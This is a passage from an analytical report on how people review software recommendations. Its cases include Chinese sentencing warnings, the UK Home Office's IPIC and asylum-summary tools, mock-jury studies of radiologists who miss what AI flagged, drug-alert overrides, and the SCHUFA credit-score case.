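Deviation warnings are closer to what the press report describes. The software extracts features from a case, such as the offence, the amount stolen, previous convictions and whether the defendant confessed. It finds past judgments with the same features and compares their outcomes with the judge's draft. If most similar thefts led to sentences of 8 to 14 months and the draft imposes 24, the system flags it. Depending on the court, the warning may go only to the judge or also to a supervisor. The December 2022 Opinions encourage courts to develop these warnings, but also assure judges that they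 are free to disregard AI.

This is human-first in the terms used for the medical trials, because the judge drafts a decision before seeing the comparison. That should protect the judge's independent view. But a judge who knows that an unusual sentence will trigger a warning can avoid the warning by drafting a more typical sentence from the start. The judge's original opinion then goes unrecorded, as it does in an AI-first workflow.

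A warning can also be misleading. The software may not account for the fact that made the judge lenient, and if courts have been too harsh on an offence for years, it will flag a fair sentence as unusual. Stern, Liebman and colleagues found in *Automating Fairness?* (2021) that Chinese courts were using automated analysis to monitor judges and standardise their decisions, although the data were incomplete and the algorithms often untested.

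Critics claim that Chinese judges accept the software's suggestions to avoid the paperwork of disagreeing. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, has warned more generally that people who depend on such technology gradually give up their own judgment. The paperwork claim is plausible and fits Albright's account of judges who respond to the negative consequences a decision will have for them. In Kentucky, the explanation took a few seconds and judges departed constantly. A written explanation that a superior may read is a much greater burden, especially if that superior influences promotions. But the critics offer no measurement of how many departures Chinese judges abandon for this reason, and Kentucky's elected judges differ from them in too many other ways to be a basis for an estimate.

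To test the effect of the warnings, officials could introduce them in some randomly chosen courts before others and compare how widely sentences vary for similar offences. This would be better than counting the warnings that judges reject, because that count leaves out judges who softened their drafts in advance. Less variation would be an improvement only if the sentences that disappeared were the wrong ones.

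The same problem applies to any duty to explain. Suppose a judge wants to depart from 100 recommendations and would be right in 60 of those cases. If the paperwork deters half of the departures at random, the judge lets 30 errors stand and avoids making 20. If it mainly deters departures the judge has doubts about, it might stop 40 bad ones and only 10 good ones, and so be well worthwhile. A one-sided duty to give reasons, like the one Britain's Home Office places on its caseworkers, does not require a judge to explain accepting a recommendation despite having doubts about it.

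## Home Office caseworkers given recommendations and summaries by software

Britain's Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, gives its enforcement staff a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The tool searches the department's records for people who meet certain written conditions and recommends an action for each. A caseworker then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and has to give an explanation only when rejecting it.

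Much of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from redacted manuals that the Home Office released in response to freedom-of-information requests. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, a page of case documents from the campaign group, includes reference manuals for caseworkers and managers and training guides for several enforcement teams. The Home Office also described the tool to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's regulator for data protection and freedom of information. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which settled a dispute over the redactions, quotes that description at length.

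### From a written rule to an enforcement action

IPIC isn't a language model, and nobody trained it on past decisions. Home Office staff wrote its "business rules", each of which includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions. A rule might pick out people who have no application pending and hold a valid passport, and recommend that a caseworker consider removing them from the country. (That example is invented, because the Home Office keeps the real conditions secret.) A recommendation then goes through these steps:

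1. The rule runs on the widest possible pool of records and produces a recommended next action for each person it selects.
2. A manager can narrow the results to suit current priorities, using filters such as location.
3. The caseworker receives the remaining cases in order of priority.
4. The caseworker considers each one and either accepts it, meaning that the action is appropriate, or rejects it and explains why.
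5. The caseworker can change the choice for a limited time, which is longer for a rejection than for an acceptance.
6. If the caseworker accepted, a member of staff still has to enter the action in the main casework system before anything happens.

Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about what the tool, IPIC, recommends. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* says that IPIC's recommendations inform decisions about detention, removal, denial of services, voluntary departure and referral to other government departments. The group's earlier article, *Automating the hostile environment*, says that the training materials also mention bail conditions, deportations and the scheme under which EU citizens could stay in Britain after Brexit. The Home Office replies that IPIC recommends only which case a caseworker should take up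 next, and never recommends granting or refusing an application or bail.

Both accounts could be literally true. A recommendation to consider someone for removal does move that person's file to the front of the queue. But by the Home Office's own definition, a caseworker who accepts the recommendation is agreeing that the action is appropriate, which is also a judgment about the person.

### Privacy International's complaint

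On 18 August 2025, Privacy International filed a complaint with the ICO about IPIC and a related tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. The complaint makes many points, which are most persuasive together.

Home Office records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status, according to Privacy International. Even a sound rule produces a wrong recommendation when the record is wrong. Migrants could often spot these mistakes at once, but the Home Office doesn't tell them that IPIC has processed their data, so they can't object before a caseworker acts. The caseworker is then the only person likely to catch the error, and the screen's design makes catching it more work than letting it through. Privacy International calls the explanation requirement and the unequal time allowed for changing a decision "design nudges". It argues that staff with a backlog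 of cases and targets to meet have a strong incentive to approve recommendations without looking hard at them.

Caseworkers who review files one at a time also can't detect unfair selection. Managers can filter cases by nationality, and the tool uses data that link people to others who have had contact with the criminal justice system. Suppose a filter sends caseworkers the files of 500 people of one nationality and 20 of another, although the cases are equally strong. Each of the 520 recommendations might look appropriate to the caseworker who reads it, because the unfairness is in how people were selected for the list.

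The second tool gives reviewers less discretion. The Home Office uses it in quarterly reviews of migrants who wear GPS ankle tags as a condition of bail. The tool calculates a "harm score", which sets the minimum time before a person can exchange the tag for a device that isn't attached to the body. It also recommends whether to make the exchange. Privacy International says that reviewers can only accept or reject this recommendation, with no option to end tracking altogether. The complaint also describes an unpublished policy that seems to treat any time a tag is out of contact as a breach of bail, in which case a flat battery could count against the wearer.

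Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* cites Home Office figures showing that staff used this second tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, or about 21 a day. Privacy International estimates that the two tools have probably produced recommendations about tens of thousands of people.

The complaint lacks evidence of how caseworkers behave. Its claim that they approve recommendations with little scrutiny is a reasonable inference from the manuals, but the manuals describe only what caseworkers see on screen.

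### The Home Office's answer, and the regulator's

The Home Office told the ICO that IPIC makes no decisions and does no profiling. It said it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. A person reviews every recommendation that would lead to a decision affecting a migrant. The Home Office added that without the tool, caseworkers would consider the same factors but would first spend time searching for the next file.

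Some of this answers the complaint well. Fixed rules treat people with identical records alike, and when a rule goes wrong, the people who wrote it can find the condition responsible, which is seldom possible with a trained model. Entering the action separately gives staff another chance to notice a mistake. How much this helps depends on who does it and what they look at. It adds little if the caseworker who accepted a recommendation just copies it into another system a minute later.

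A department that sets no target for acceptances can still expect each caseworker to finish a certain number of cases a day. Staff would then have a reason to prefer the quicker button, even if no manager cares which one they press.

The Home Office also says it checks its data and rules every year by drawing a random sample from a rule or feature. This could show that a rule is selecting people it shouldn't, but the check as described doesn't cover whether caseworkers accepted recommendations they should have rejected.

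Neither the decision notice nor Privacy International's account of its complaint gives the rate at which staff accept the software's recommendations. Even a published rate wouldn't show how well staff check them.

Privacy International asked the ICO for an enforcement notice ordering the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools or, failing that, to make them comply with the law. Computer Weekly's headline says the ICO is investigating, but the article reports only that Privacy International has complained. Privacy International's case documents page lists the complaint and its annexes but no decision from the ICO.

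The ICO's earlier rulings point in both directions. In November 2024, it accepted the Home Office's explanation that IPIC isn't an automated decision-making tool. But the question then was whether the Home Office could keep parts of the manuals secret, and answering it didn't require the ICO to find out how carefully caseworkers check recommendations. On the GPS tags themselves, Computer Weekly reports, the ICO had already upheld a complaint from Privacy International and issued a formal warning to the Home Office for failing to assess how intrusive constant tracking is. (Whether a caseworker's click is enough human involvement to satisfy data-protection law is a separate question about the law on automated decisions.)

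### The cost of saying no

A few minutes' writing looks like too small a burden to affect whether the state detains somebody. How much it matters depends on what else the caseworker has at stake. Let *p* be the chance, in the caseworker's view, that a recommendation is wrong. Let *v* be the cost to the caseworker of accepting a wrong one, whether in trouble with a manager or in a bad conscience, and *w* the cost of rejecting a right one. Let *r* be the effort of writing the explanation. The caseworker rejects when

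p × v > (1 − p) × w + r

which is the same as

p > (w + r) / (v + w)

Suppose that *v* and *w* are both 10. If no explanation is needed, the caseworker rejects any recommendation that seems more likely wrong than right. If having to explain a rejection adds a burden of 2, the caseworker must be more than 60% sure that the recommendation is wrong. If caseworkers never hear what became of the people in their files, mistakes in either direction may carry a weight of only 4 for them, and the same burden raises the threshold to 75%. At a weight of 2, the threshold reaches 100% and they never reject anything. These numbers are invented, but the duty to explain does tilt decisions most in offices where staff learn least about their mistakes.

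The burden also affects whether the caseworker opens the file. For someone who mainly wants to clear the list, reading a file is worthwhile only if it might lead them to reject the recommendation, and rejecting it means more work. Accepting it straight away saves both the reading and the writing.

The one-sided rule has a decent defence. A recommendation from a fixed rule already comes with a reason, which is that the person met the rule's conditions. A caseworker who agrees can be assumed to accept that reason, but one who disagrees has given no reason until they write it down. Without a note, a colleague who opens the file later sees only that somebody decided not to act. Requiring a note also makes it harder to reject a case out of laziness or favouritism.

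This defence works less well for IPIC than for bail in Kentucky, where judges had to explain being harsher than the recommendation. Most of the actions on Privacy International's list go against the migrant, so the caseworker has to explain leaving someone alone but not agreeing that detention is worth considering. The rule's conditions also explain only why it selected the person, not whether the caseworker considered a fact outside the rule, such as a child's operation next week.

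There may be an innocent reason why caseworkers have less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection. An accepted action moves on to another system, where reversing it could cause confusion, while a rejected one can wait. Still, a caseworker who has doubts the next day may find that only the rejections can be changed.

Written rejections help the tool's owners find faults in its rules. If 40 caseworkers reject recommendations from the same rule because the person had an appeal pending, the owners know which condition to fix. But they learn only about mistakes that staff notice and explain. If a rule produces 100 wrong recommendations a month, staff might catch 60 in January but only 30 in December, because they have grown used to accepting them. Logged rejections would fall by half, just as they could if the rule had improved. Allegheny County's planned feedback on overrides has the same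 gap.

### Experiments on making people answer for their decisions

The main evidence on whether accountability reduces automation bias comes from aviation research. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task and an automated aid that sometimes missed an event and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. They told some students they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Those who had to answer for other things, such as response speed, didn't show the same improvement.

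Professionals were harder to influence. In an earlier simulator study of airline pilots, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability from outside made no clear difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. That might mean that a sense of accountability helps, or just that conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more carefully.

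In a later experiment closer to office work, *Check the Box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) asked participants to shortlist job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants warned that the system could make mistakes checked its output more, but those told that they were responsible for the decision did not. This doesn't contradict the result with students, because being told that one is responsible is a much weaker form of accountability than expecting to justify one's choices to somebody. It does suggest that a line in a manual saying that the final decision rests with the caseworker will achieve very little.

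None of these experiments tested a duty to explain only disagreement. The students who improved expected to answer for their accuracy whether or not they followed the aid. A Home Office caseworker who accepts a bad recommendation does not have to explain the decision at the time. If people check most carefully what they expect to have to justify, the rule should produce well-considered rejections but do nothing to stop caseworkers from accepting bad recommendations because of automation bias.

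### Reasons for both answers, or a random audit

One alternative is to require a reason for every decision. In the formula above, *r* then appears on both sides and cancels out, so the caseworker again rejects any recommendation that seems more likely wrong than right. Another is to require no extra writing and have a second caseworker re-examine a random sample of files.

The table compares the three arrangements for 1,000 recommendations. It assumes that writing a reason takes three minutes, re-examining a file takes 20 minutes, and the sample contains 50 files. It also assumes that staff accept half of the recommendations, a round number used for the arithmetic and not an estimate of how often Home Office staff accept them.

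| Arrangement | Extra staff time | What it shows about acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for rejections only | 25 hours | Nothing |
| Reasons for both | 50 hours | A reason for each, possibly a stock phrase |
| Random audit of 50 files | 17 hours | A rough estimate of how many were wrong |

Requiring caseworkers to give reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it takes a lot of time, and it may not make them think much more carefully. Kentucky judges could satisfy their duty to give reasons with the words "flight risk", and a caseworker who has to justify 50 acceptances a day will soon be pasting in "meets criteria". It would be better to ask for a detail that isn't on the recommendation screen, such as the date of the person's last letter from a lawyer, so that the caseworker has to open the file.

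An audit holds caseworkers accountable in the way that worked for the students, because every decision is equally likely to be examined. It also provides an estimate of the correction rate, which can't be calculated from a log of rejections. For the audit to work, the auditor has to judge the original records before seeing the software's recommendation or the colleague's answer. Otherwise the auditor is also working AI-first, and could anchor on the colleague's answer as well as the recommendation.

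Small samples can easily miss uncommon mistakes. If 2% of acceptances are wrong, an auditor needs to examine about 150 accepted files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An audit also doesn't help people whose files weren't sampled, some of whom the Home Office may have detained by mistake. An office could reasonably ask for a short reason for each rejection, so that the rule's authors know what to fix, and audit mostly acceptances.

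### Asylum interviews condensed by a language model

IPIC gives the caseworker a proposal they can reject. Another Home Office tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, uses a language model to condense the transcript of an asylum interview, but makes no proposal. In the interview, applicants describe what happened to them and why they fear going home. The caseworker then decides whether that fear is well founded, and the law requires them to consider all the material facts.

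The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) says caseworkers spend a lot of time analysing interview transcripts and looking up policy on applicants' countries. The department tested a tool that summarises the transcripts, together with Asylum Policy Search, which finds and summarises country information. The transcript summaries saved an average of 23 minutes a case in the pilot, but 9% of them were inaccurate. At that rate, a caseworker who decides ten cases a week would get an average of almost one inaccurate summary a week.

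The 9% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as inaccurate. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a March 2026 legal opinion commissioned by the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, points out that the Home Office hasn't explained how it measured accuracy or how serious the errors were. A misspelled village name and an invented confession might each count as one inaccurate summary. It is also unclear whether the model made things up or condensed real statements badly. The evaluation of the policy search tool seems to have relied on users' opinions, and 5% of users said they weren't confident in its accuracy, but users can be confident in an incomplete answer.

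Suppose an applicant tells the interviewer he was arrested at a demonstration. An hour later, while answering a question about his brother, he mentions that the police came back in the spring and held them both for a week. The summary includes only the first arrest. A caseworker who reads it might conclude that the police lost interest in the applicant after the demonstration, and refuse the claim.

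No record would show that the software had influenced this decision. The summary didn't recommend a refusal, so the caseworker had no recommendation to accept or reject. The refusal letter would set out the caseworker's own reasoning, which might be sound given the facts in the summary. If a more careful colleague read the whole transcript, found the second arrest and correctly granted asylum, no record would show that they had departed from the summary either. The Home Office could count rejected IPIC recommendations, but it has nothing equivalent to count for summaries, whether or not caseworkers are catching the omissions.

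Invented statements are easier to deal with than omissions. A caseworker who doubts a sentence in the summary can look for it in the transcript, although Open Rights Group's lawyers say the tool has no way to cross-reference its output with the source. Links from each sentence to the relevant passage would make this much easier, but they would not reveal an omission such as the second arrest, because they would cover only what the summary includes.

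The caseworker has to read the transcript to find it, and doing that thoroughly makes it difficult to save the full 23 minutes. Some of the saving may be harmless, because a reader who knows from a good summary the outline of a story and what to look for gets through the details faster. The rest comes from reading less. The legal opinion found no clear guidance telling caseworkers that they must still consider all the original material, and no technical measure or audit to make sure that they do. It was written for a campaign group from public documents, so the Home Office may have unpublished safeguards.

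Caseworkers are probably using the summarisation tool now. According to the opinion, the Home Office planned to launch it in January 2026, and the policy search tool was in place by November 2025. The opinion elsewhere describes both tools as rolled out, but it cites no announcement that the summarisation tool launched on schedule.

More detail about the pilots may not appear soon. The Home Office refused a request for information about how it had evaluated its asylum AI tools. In June 2026, the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) upheld the refusal on the grounds that the information concerned the formulation of government policy and that some of it had been provided in confidence.

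Open Rights Group's lawyers say they have seen no adequate assessment of whether the tools make decisions worse. The obvious test would be to randomly assign caseworkers to decide cases from either the transcript alone or the transcript and summary, then compare their decisions. Comparing summaries with transcripts can establish how many facts are missing, but finding out how many refusals result from those omissions requires comparing decisions.

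Applicants are the people most likely to notice if a summary leaves out their arrest. The Home Office could send the summary to them or their lawyers before making the decision and ask what is missing. This would mean paying for translation and delaying the decision somewhat. Applicants might also use the opportunity to improve their story, though the caseworker could check any addition against the transcript. According to the opinion, the Home Office doesn't currently show applicants the summary or tell them that it uses AI in deciding their claims.

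## Disagreement with software in medical records and before juries

A Home Office caseworker who rejects a software recommendation explains the decision to colleagues and managers, but a doctor who rejects one may have to defend the decision in court, because a patient who sues for malpractice can usually obtain the medical record. If the hospital kept the software's output, jurors can learn that the software detected something the doctor missed.

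Few such cases have reached a verdict so far. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* points out that most malpractice claims settle out of court and the rest take years to reach a verdict. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor. To find out sooner how juries might react, researchers have asked members of the public to decide invented cases.

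### When the software found what the radiologist missed

Grayson Baird, Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment of this kind in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. One group of 652 people read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and another group of 682 read about one who missed a cancer. Each person saw one of five versions, chosen at random, and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

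| What jurors read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed the abnormality, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the abnormality, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case, but the share of participants who sided with the patient was nearly 17 percentage points higher when the AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. This difference may be fair to the radiologist, because an alert is a reason to look again and some evidence that the bleed was visible.

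Telling jurors about the AI's errors helped the radiologist, though less in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein attributes this to people's tendency to think of AI as magic, and says they sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the version in which half of the alerts were false. It fits less well when the AI and the radiologist agreed, because a 1% error rate makes the software sound excellent. Jurors may have reasoned that if such a good system also missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see.

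They could easily have been misled. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. Software that calls every scan normal would miss all 10, but its negative results would also be wrong only 1% of the time. A 50% error rate among positive results can sound worse than it is. In the Swedish mammography trial, only about one woman in 14 with the top score had cancer, so software whose alerts were right half the time would have been far more precise. Both figures depend on how common the disease is, and a jury that hears only one of them learns little about how good the software is.

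### One reading or two

The same group's next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, again involved a brain bleed but changed the radiologist's routine. In the scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor orders a CT scan before giving t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen a bleed. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient gets the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

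Half of the 282 participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, knowing about the flag. The others read that the radiologist had interpreted it first without the AI and again after seeing the flag, reaching the same conclusion both times. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 people (74.7%) sided with the patient after a single reading and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from these counts, is 11 to 33 percentage points. Penn State announced that jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the increase calculated from the counts is 41%. The 52.9% after two readings is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment's version without AI.

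The two routines differed in both the number and order of readings. No juror judged a radiologist who read the scan twice after seeing the flag, so jurors may have given credit for an independent first opinion or simply for the extra effort. The researchers did not investigate the reason.

In an AJMC interview, *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between legal protection and the extra time a second reading takes. The second reading may not protect the patient, however. It changed nothing in this story, and real radiologists who have already given an answer seldom revise it after seeing the software's. A hospital that adopts two readings could therefore reduce its legal risk and still miss as many bleeds as before.

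A record of both readings could also hurt a radiologist. If it showed that she had found the bleed on her own and then dropped the finding after the software marked the scan normal, jurors might well judge her more harshly than if she had never seen the bleed. The experiment did not test this scenario.

In both experiments, people read a short account online and answered alone. A real jury hears expert witnesses, sees the scan and has to agree on a verdict after discussion, and any of these could shrink the effect of an alert. An expert might explain, for instance, how often the software flags a harmless shadow. The experiments are still relevant to claims that never reach a courtroom, because lawyers settle cases partly by guessing what a jury would do.

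### Whether agreeing with the software is the safer choice

Baird describes radiologists' worry in Penn State's account: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." A radiologist who dismisses a correct alert leaves evidence against herself, while following a false alarm sends a healthy patient for another scan, which costs money and causes anxiety but seldom leads to a lawsuit. If radiologists see it this way, they will follow alerts even when they don't believe them.

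The mock-jury experiment supports the first part of this argument. It did not test false alarms, because the radiologist missed something in every version. The closest test of whether agreeing with the AI protects a doctor was the version in which the AI also missed the bleed. The share siding with the patient was only 6.3 points lower in that version than with no AI (p = 0.33). With about 130 people reading each version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest protective effect.

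Better evidence on following bad advice comes from research on treatment. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor accepts or rejects an AI system's recommendation and the patient comes to harm. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The German samples matter because courts there rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than lay jurors.

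The patient has ovarian cancer, and the AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. Rearranging the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave shows what the software's support was worth:

| Dose given | AI's recommendation | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
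|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Unusual | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

Americans and German physicians rated a doctor who harmed a patient with an unusual dose more favorably if the AI had recommended the dose, by 0.42 points among Americans and 0.76 among the physicians. German adults rated the two cases almost the same. So, at least before some audiences, following harmful advice can be easier to defend than making the same harmful choice without it.

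That doesn't mean that a doctor should always follow the software. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, all three groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally, which leaves the doctor free to choose. Doctors were rated lower for rejecting advice that matched standard care, but rejecting that advice also means departing from what colleagues do. The differences were also small, and every average was above the middle of the scale. Rules set in advance excluded nearly half of the American participants, for unfinished surveys and failed attention checks.

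A rough calculation suggests that the legal penalty for dismissing an alert should change a radiologist's decisions only slightly. It assumes that losing a lawsuit is 100 times as bad for her as ordering a needless scan, that every missed bleed leads to a lawsuit, and that her chances of losing match the jurors' percentages (56.3% without an alert and 72.9% with one). Without an alert, she should order the scan once the chance of a bleed exceeds about 1.8% (1 ÷ 56.3). With an alert, the threshold is about 1.4% (1 ÷ 72.9). Fear of a lawsuit may affect her decisions more than this calculation suggests. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, and 21 were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI.

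### Telling radiologists that the AI's result will stay on file

Only a small pilot has tested whether a permanent record changes how radiologists read. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists decide from the same 90 chest X-rays, on four occasions at least a month apart, whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The radiologists worked without AI the first time, then saw results that supposedly came from an AI program but that a researcher had chosen, with 12 deliberate errors. The researchers told them before one of these three sessions that the AI's results would not be saved, and before the other two that they would be. In the last session, a box also marked any suspicious area.

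| AI's results | Wrong follow-ups when the AI raised a false alarm | Cancers missed when the AI called the X-ray normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| Deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| Kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| Kept, with a box | 80.5% | 20.7% |

Radiologists agreed with the AI's mistakes slightly more often when they thought the results would stay on file. The difference was statistically significant for false alarms (p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues infer that agreeing with an AI whose results are kept on file is the legally safe option.

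This evidence is very thin. The analysis covers five radiologists and eight false alarms, or 40 readings in each session, so a gap of 5.5 points amounts to about two readings. The researchers excluded a sixth radiologist who saw through the cover story. The other five knew they were in a study and that no patient could sue them, so they may have been reacting to the thought of somebody comparing their answers with the AI's. The wrong advice also had a much larger effect than any effect of keeping the AI's results on record. Even when the results were deleted, false alarms raised the rate of unnecessary follow-ups by 29 points compared with reading without AI.

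### What hospitals learned from drug alerts

For many years, prescribing software has prompted doctors to explain why they override its alerts. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact, or one the patient is allergic to, an alert interrupts the order. These alerts generally follow fixed rules. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, and many systems prompt for a reason for the override, which the doctor types or picks from a menu.

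Doctors routinely override software alerts, and many of these overrides are appropriate. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts, of which doctors overrode 52.6%. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53% appropriate. The share judged appropriate was 92% for allergy alerts and 12% for alerts about patients' kidney function, so a hospital can't tell from its overall override rate alone whether its doctors are dismissing irrelevant alerts or important ones.

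How often doctors give a reason for overriding an alert depends largely on whether the software requires one. Where it does, every override has a reason, but the reason may be uninformative. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) compared ten American sites, whose menus offered between 3 and 100 choices, some unrelated to drug interactions. Three kinds of reason accounted for 78% of all overrides: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk.

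"Will monitor" is a promise that is broken if nobody orders the blood test. The doctor who chose it may have meant it, or may have learned that it closes the alert window. A reason chosen from a menu has an advantage over a typed one because software can act on it. Choosing "will monitor" could bring up an order for the test, and the hospital could later count how many patients had it. A menu also makes it easy to see when doctors keep calling the same alert inaccurate.

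Typed comments can reveal faults that menu options don't cover. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues read the comments that clinicians had left when overriding 120 alert rules at one health system. Sixty-two of the rules turned out to be broken, and they kept misfiring until somebody read the comments. Irritated wording helped to identify the broken rules, but the number of comments didn't. The study included only rules with at least ten comments, so the proportion of broken rules is presumably lower among alert rules in general.

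Much of this applies less well to a diagnosis or a long written assessment by AI. A drug alert contains one claim, which the doctor accepts or rejects, but an assessment may contain five diagnoses and seven next steps. A doctor who agrees with most of it has not clearly overridden anything, and a menu would have to let the doctor indicate which part they rejected. Doctors often know at once why a drug alert is wrong, for example because the patient has taken both drugs for years. The right diagnosis may take months to emerge.

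AI assessments are less frequent than drug alerts, so doctors have more time to explain each disagreement. A doctor who overrides 60 drug alerts a day and spends ten seconds on each reason uses ten minutes. In the same time, the doctor could spend two minutes explaining each of five disagreements with an AI's diagnosis, enough to name the finding that made the difference. That advantage would disappear if hospitals attached an AI assessment to every test result and message.

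### Keeping the output and the reason in the patient's record

Professional bodies have so far been clearer about wanting explanations than about where to keep them. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the American boards that license and discipline doctors. Under its policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), doctors should be prepared to explain why they followed or rejected an AI's recommendation, according to TechTarget. The Home Office, by contrast, puts a one-sided duty to give reasons on its caseworkers. Doctors can be prepared to explain a decision without writing the explanation down, though another summary, *FSMB Recommendations for the Ethical Integration of AI in Healthcare*, also mentions documentation. FSMB (2026) has since set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines,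 with particular attention to tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision.

In 2026, the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved the college's first practice parameter, a formal guidance document, for imaging AI (*First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*, 2026). The ACR expects practices to follow their organisation's policy on how AI results enter the medical record and how long they stay there. It asks practices to consider whether the output should go into the record immediately or only after review, and whether radiologists should report the output and any disagreement with it. The guidance doesn't recommend an answer to either question, though some states' laws may require radiologists to report the output. Practices may also monitor how often each radiologist overrides the software.

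ACR also says its guidance doesn't set a legal standard of care and cautions against using it in litigation. Courts may still consider it. ACR's footnote cites an Arizona appeal in which a concurring opinion called such guidelines useful for determining the duty a doctor owes.

Keeping everything helps the patient, who can't show that a doctor ignored a correct alert if the hospital has deleted it. The next doctor also benefits from knowing that the software flagged a shadow and why a colleague dismissed it. A hospital needs the output, the doctor's decision and the eventual diagnosis to calculate how often its staff correct the software's mistakes. A written reason, such as "the marked area is an old scar, unchanged since 2023", may also give the doctor a better defence than no explanation. No mock jury has tested that, but Bernstein and his co-author Brian Sheppard, a law professor, stressed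 careful documentation in a podcast described by AJMC (2026).

The case against rests partly on the incentive to agree and partly on what happens to false alarms. In some institutions, according to *Radiologist burnout*, the AI's findings stay permanently on the stored images. Every later reader can then see a false alarm and may anchor on it, and a lawyer can find it after something else goes wrong. If a hospital's software marked 30 harmless shadows a day, its radiologists would have to write 30 justifications or leave 30 disagreements unexplained. They would soon be writing "no significant abnormality" each time, much as prescribers choose "will monitor".

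Deleting the output is still a poor answer. It would destroy evidence of the software's and the doctor's mistakes to remove an effect that amounted to two readings in a pilot study. A hospital could instead keep the output with the software's version and its error rates on that kind of scan, since error rates changed what mock jurors thought. It could ask radiologists for a specific reason when they dismiss an alert for something dangerous, such as a bleed, and only a click when they dismiss other alerts. If it also checked a sample of the alerts that radiologists accepted, they could no longer count on avoiding scrutiny by agreeing with the software.

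## When the law treats the first assessment as the decision

Malpractice law treats the doctor as having made the decision and the software as having only advised. But in December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be the decision if a bank relies on it heavily enough, even though the bank chooses whether to lend. How readily a reviewer accepts the software's answer can therefore determine which legal rules apply and to whom.

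### A credit score and the bank that used it

SCHUFA, a private German company, gives lenders a score for the probability that somebody will repay a loan. It groups the person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as they did. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, known only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

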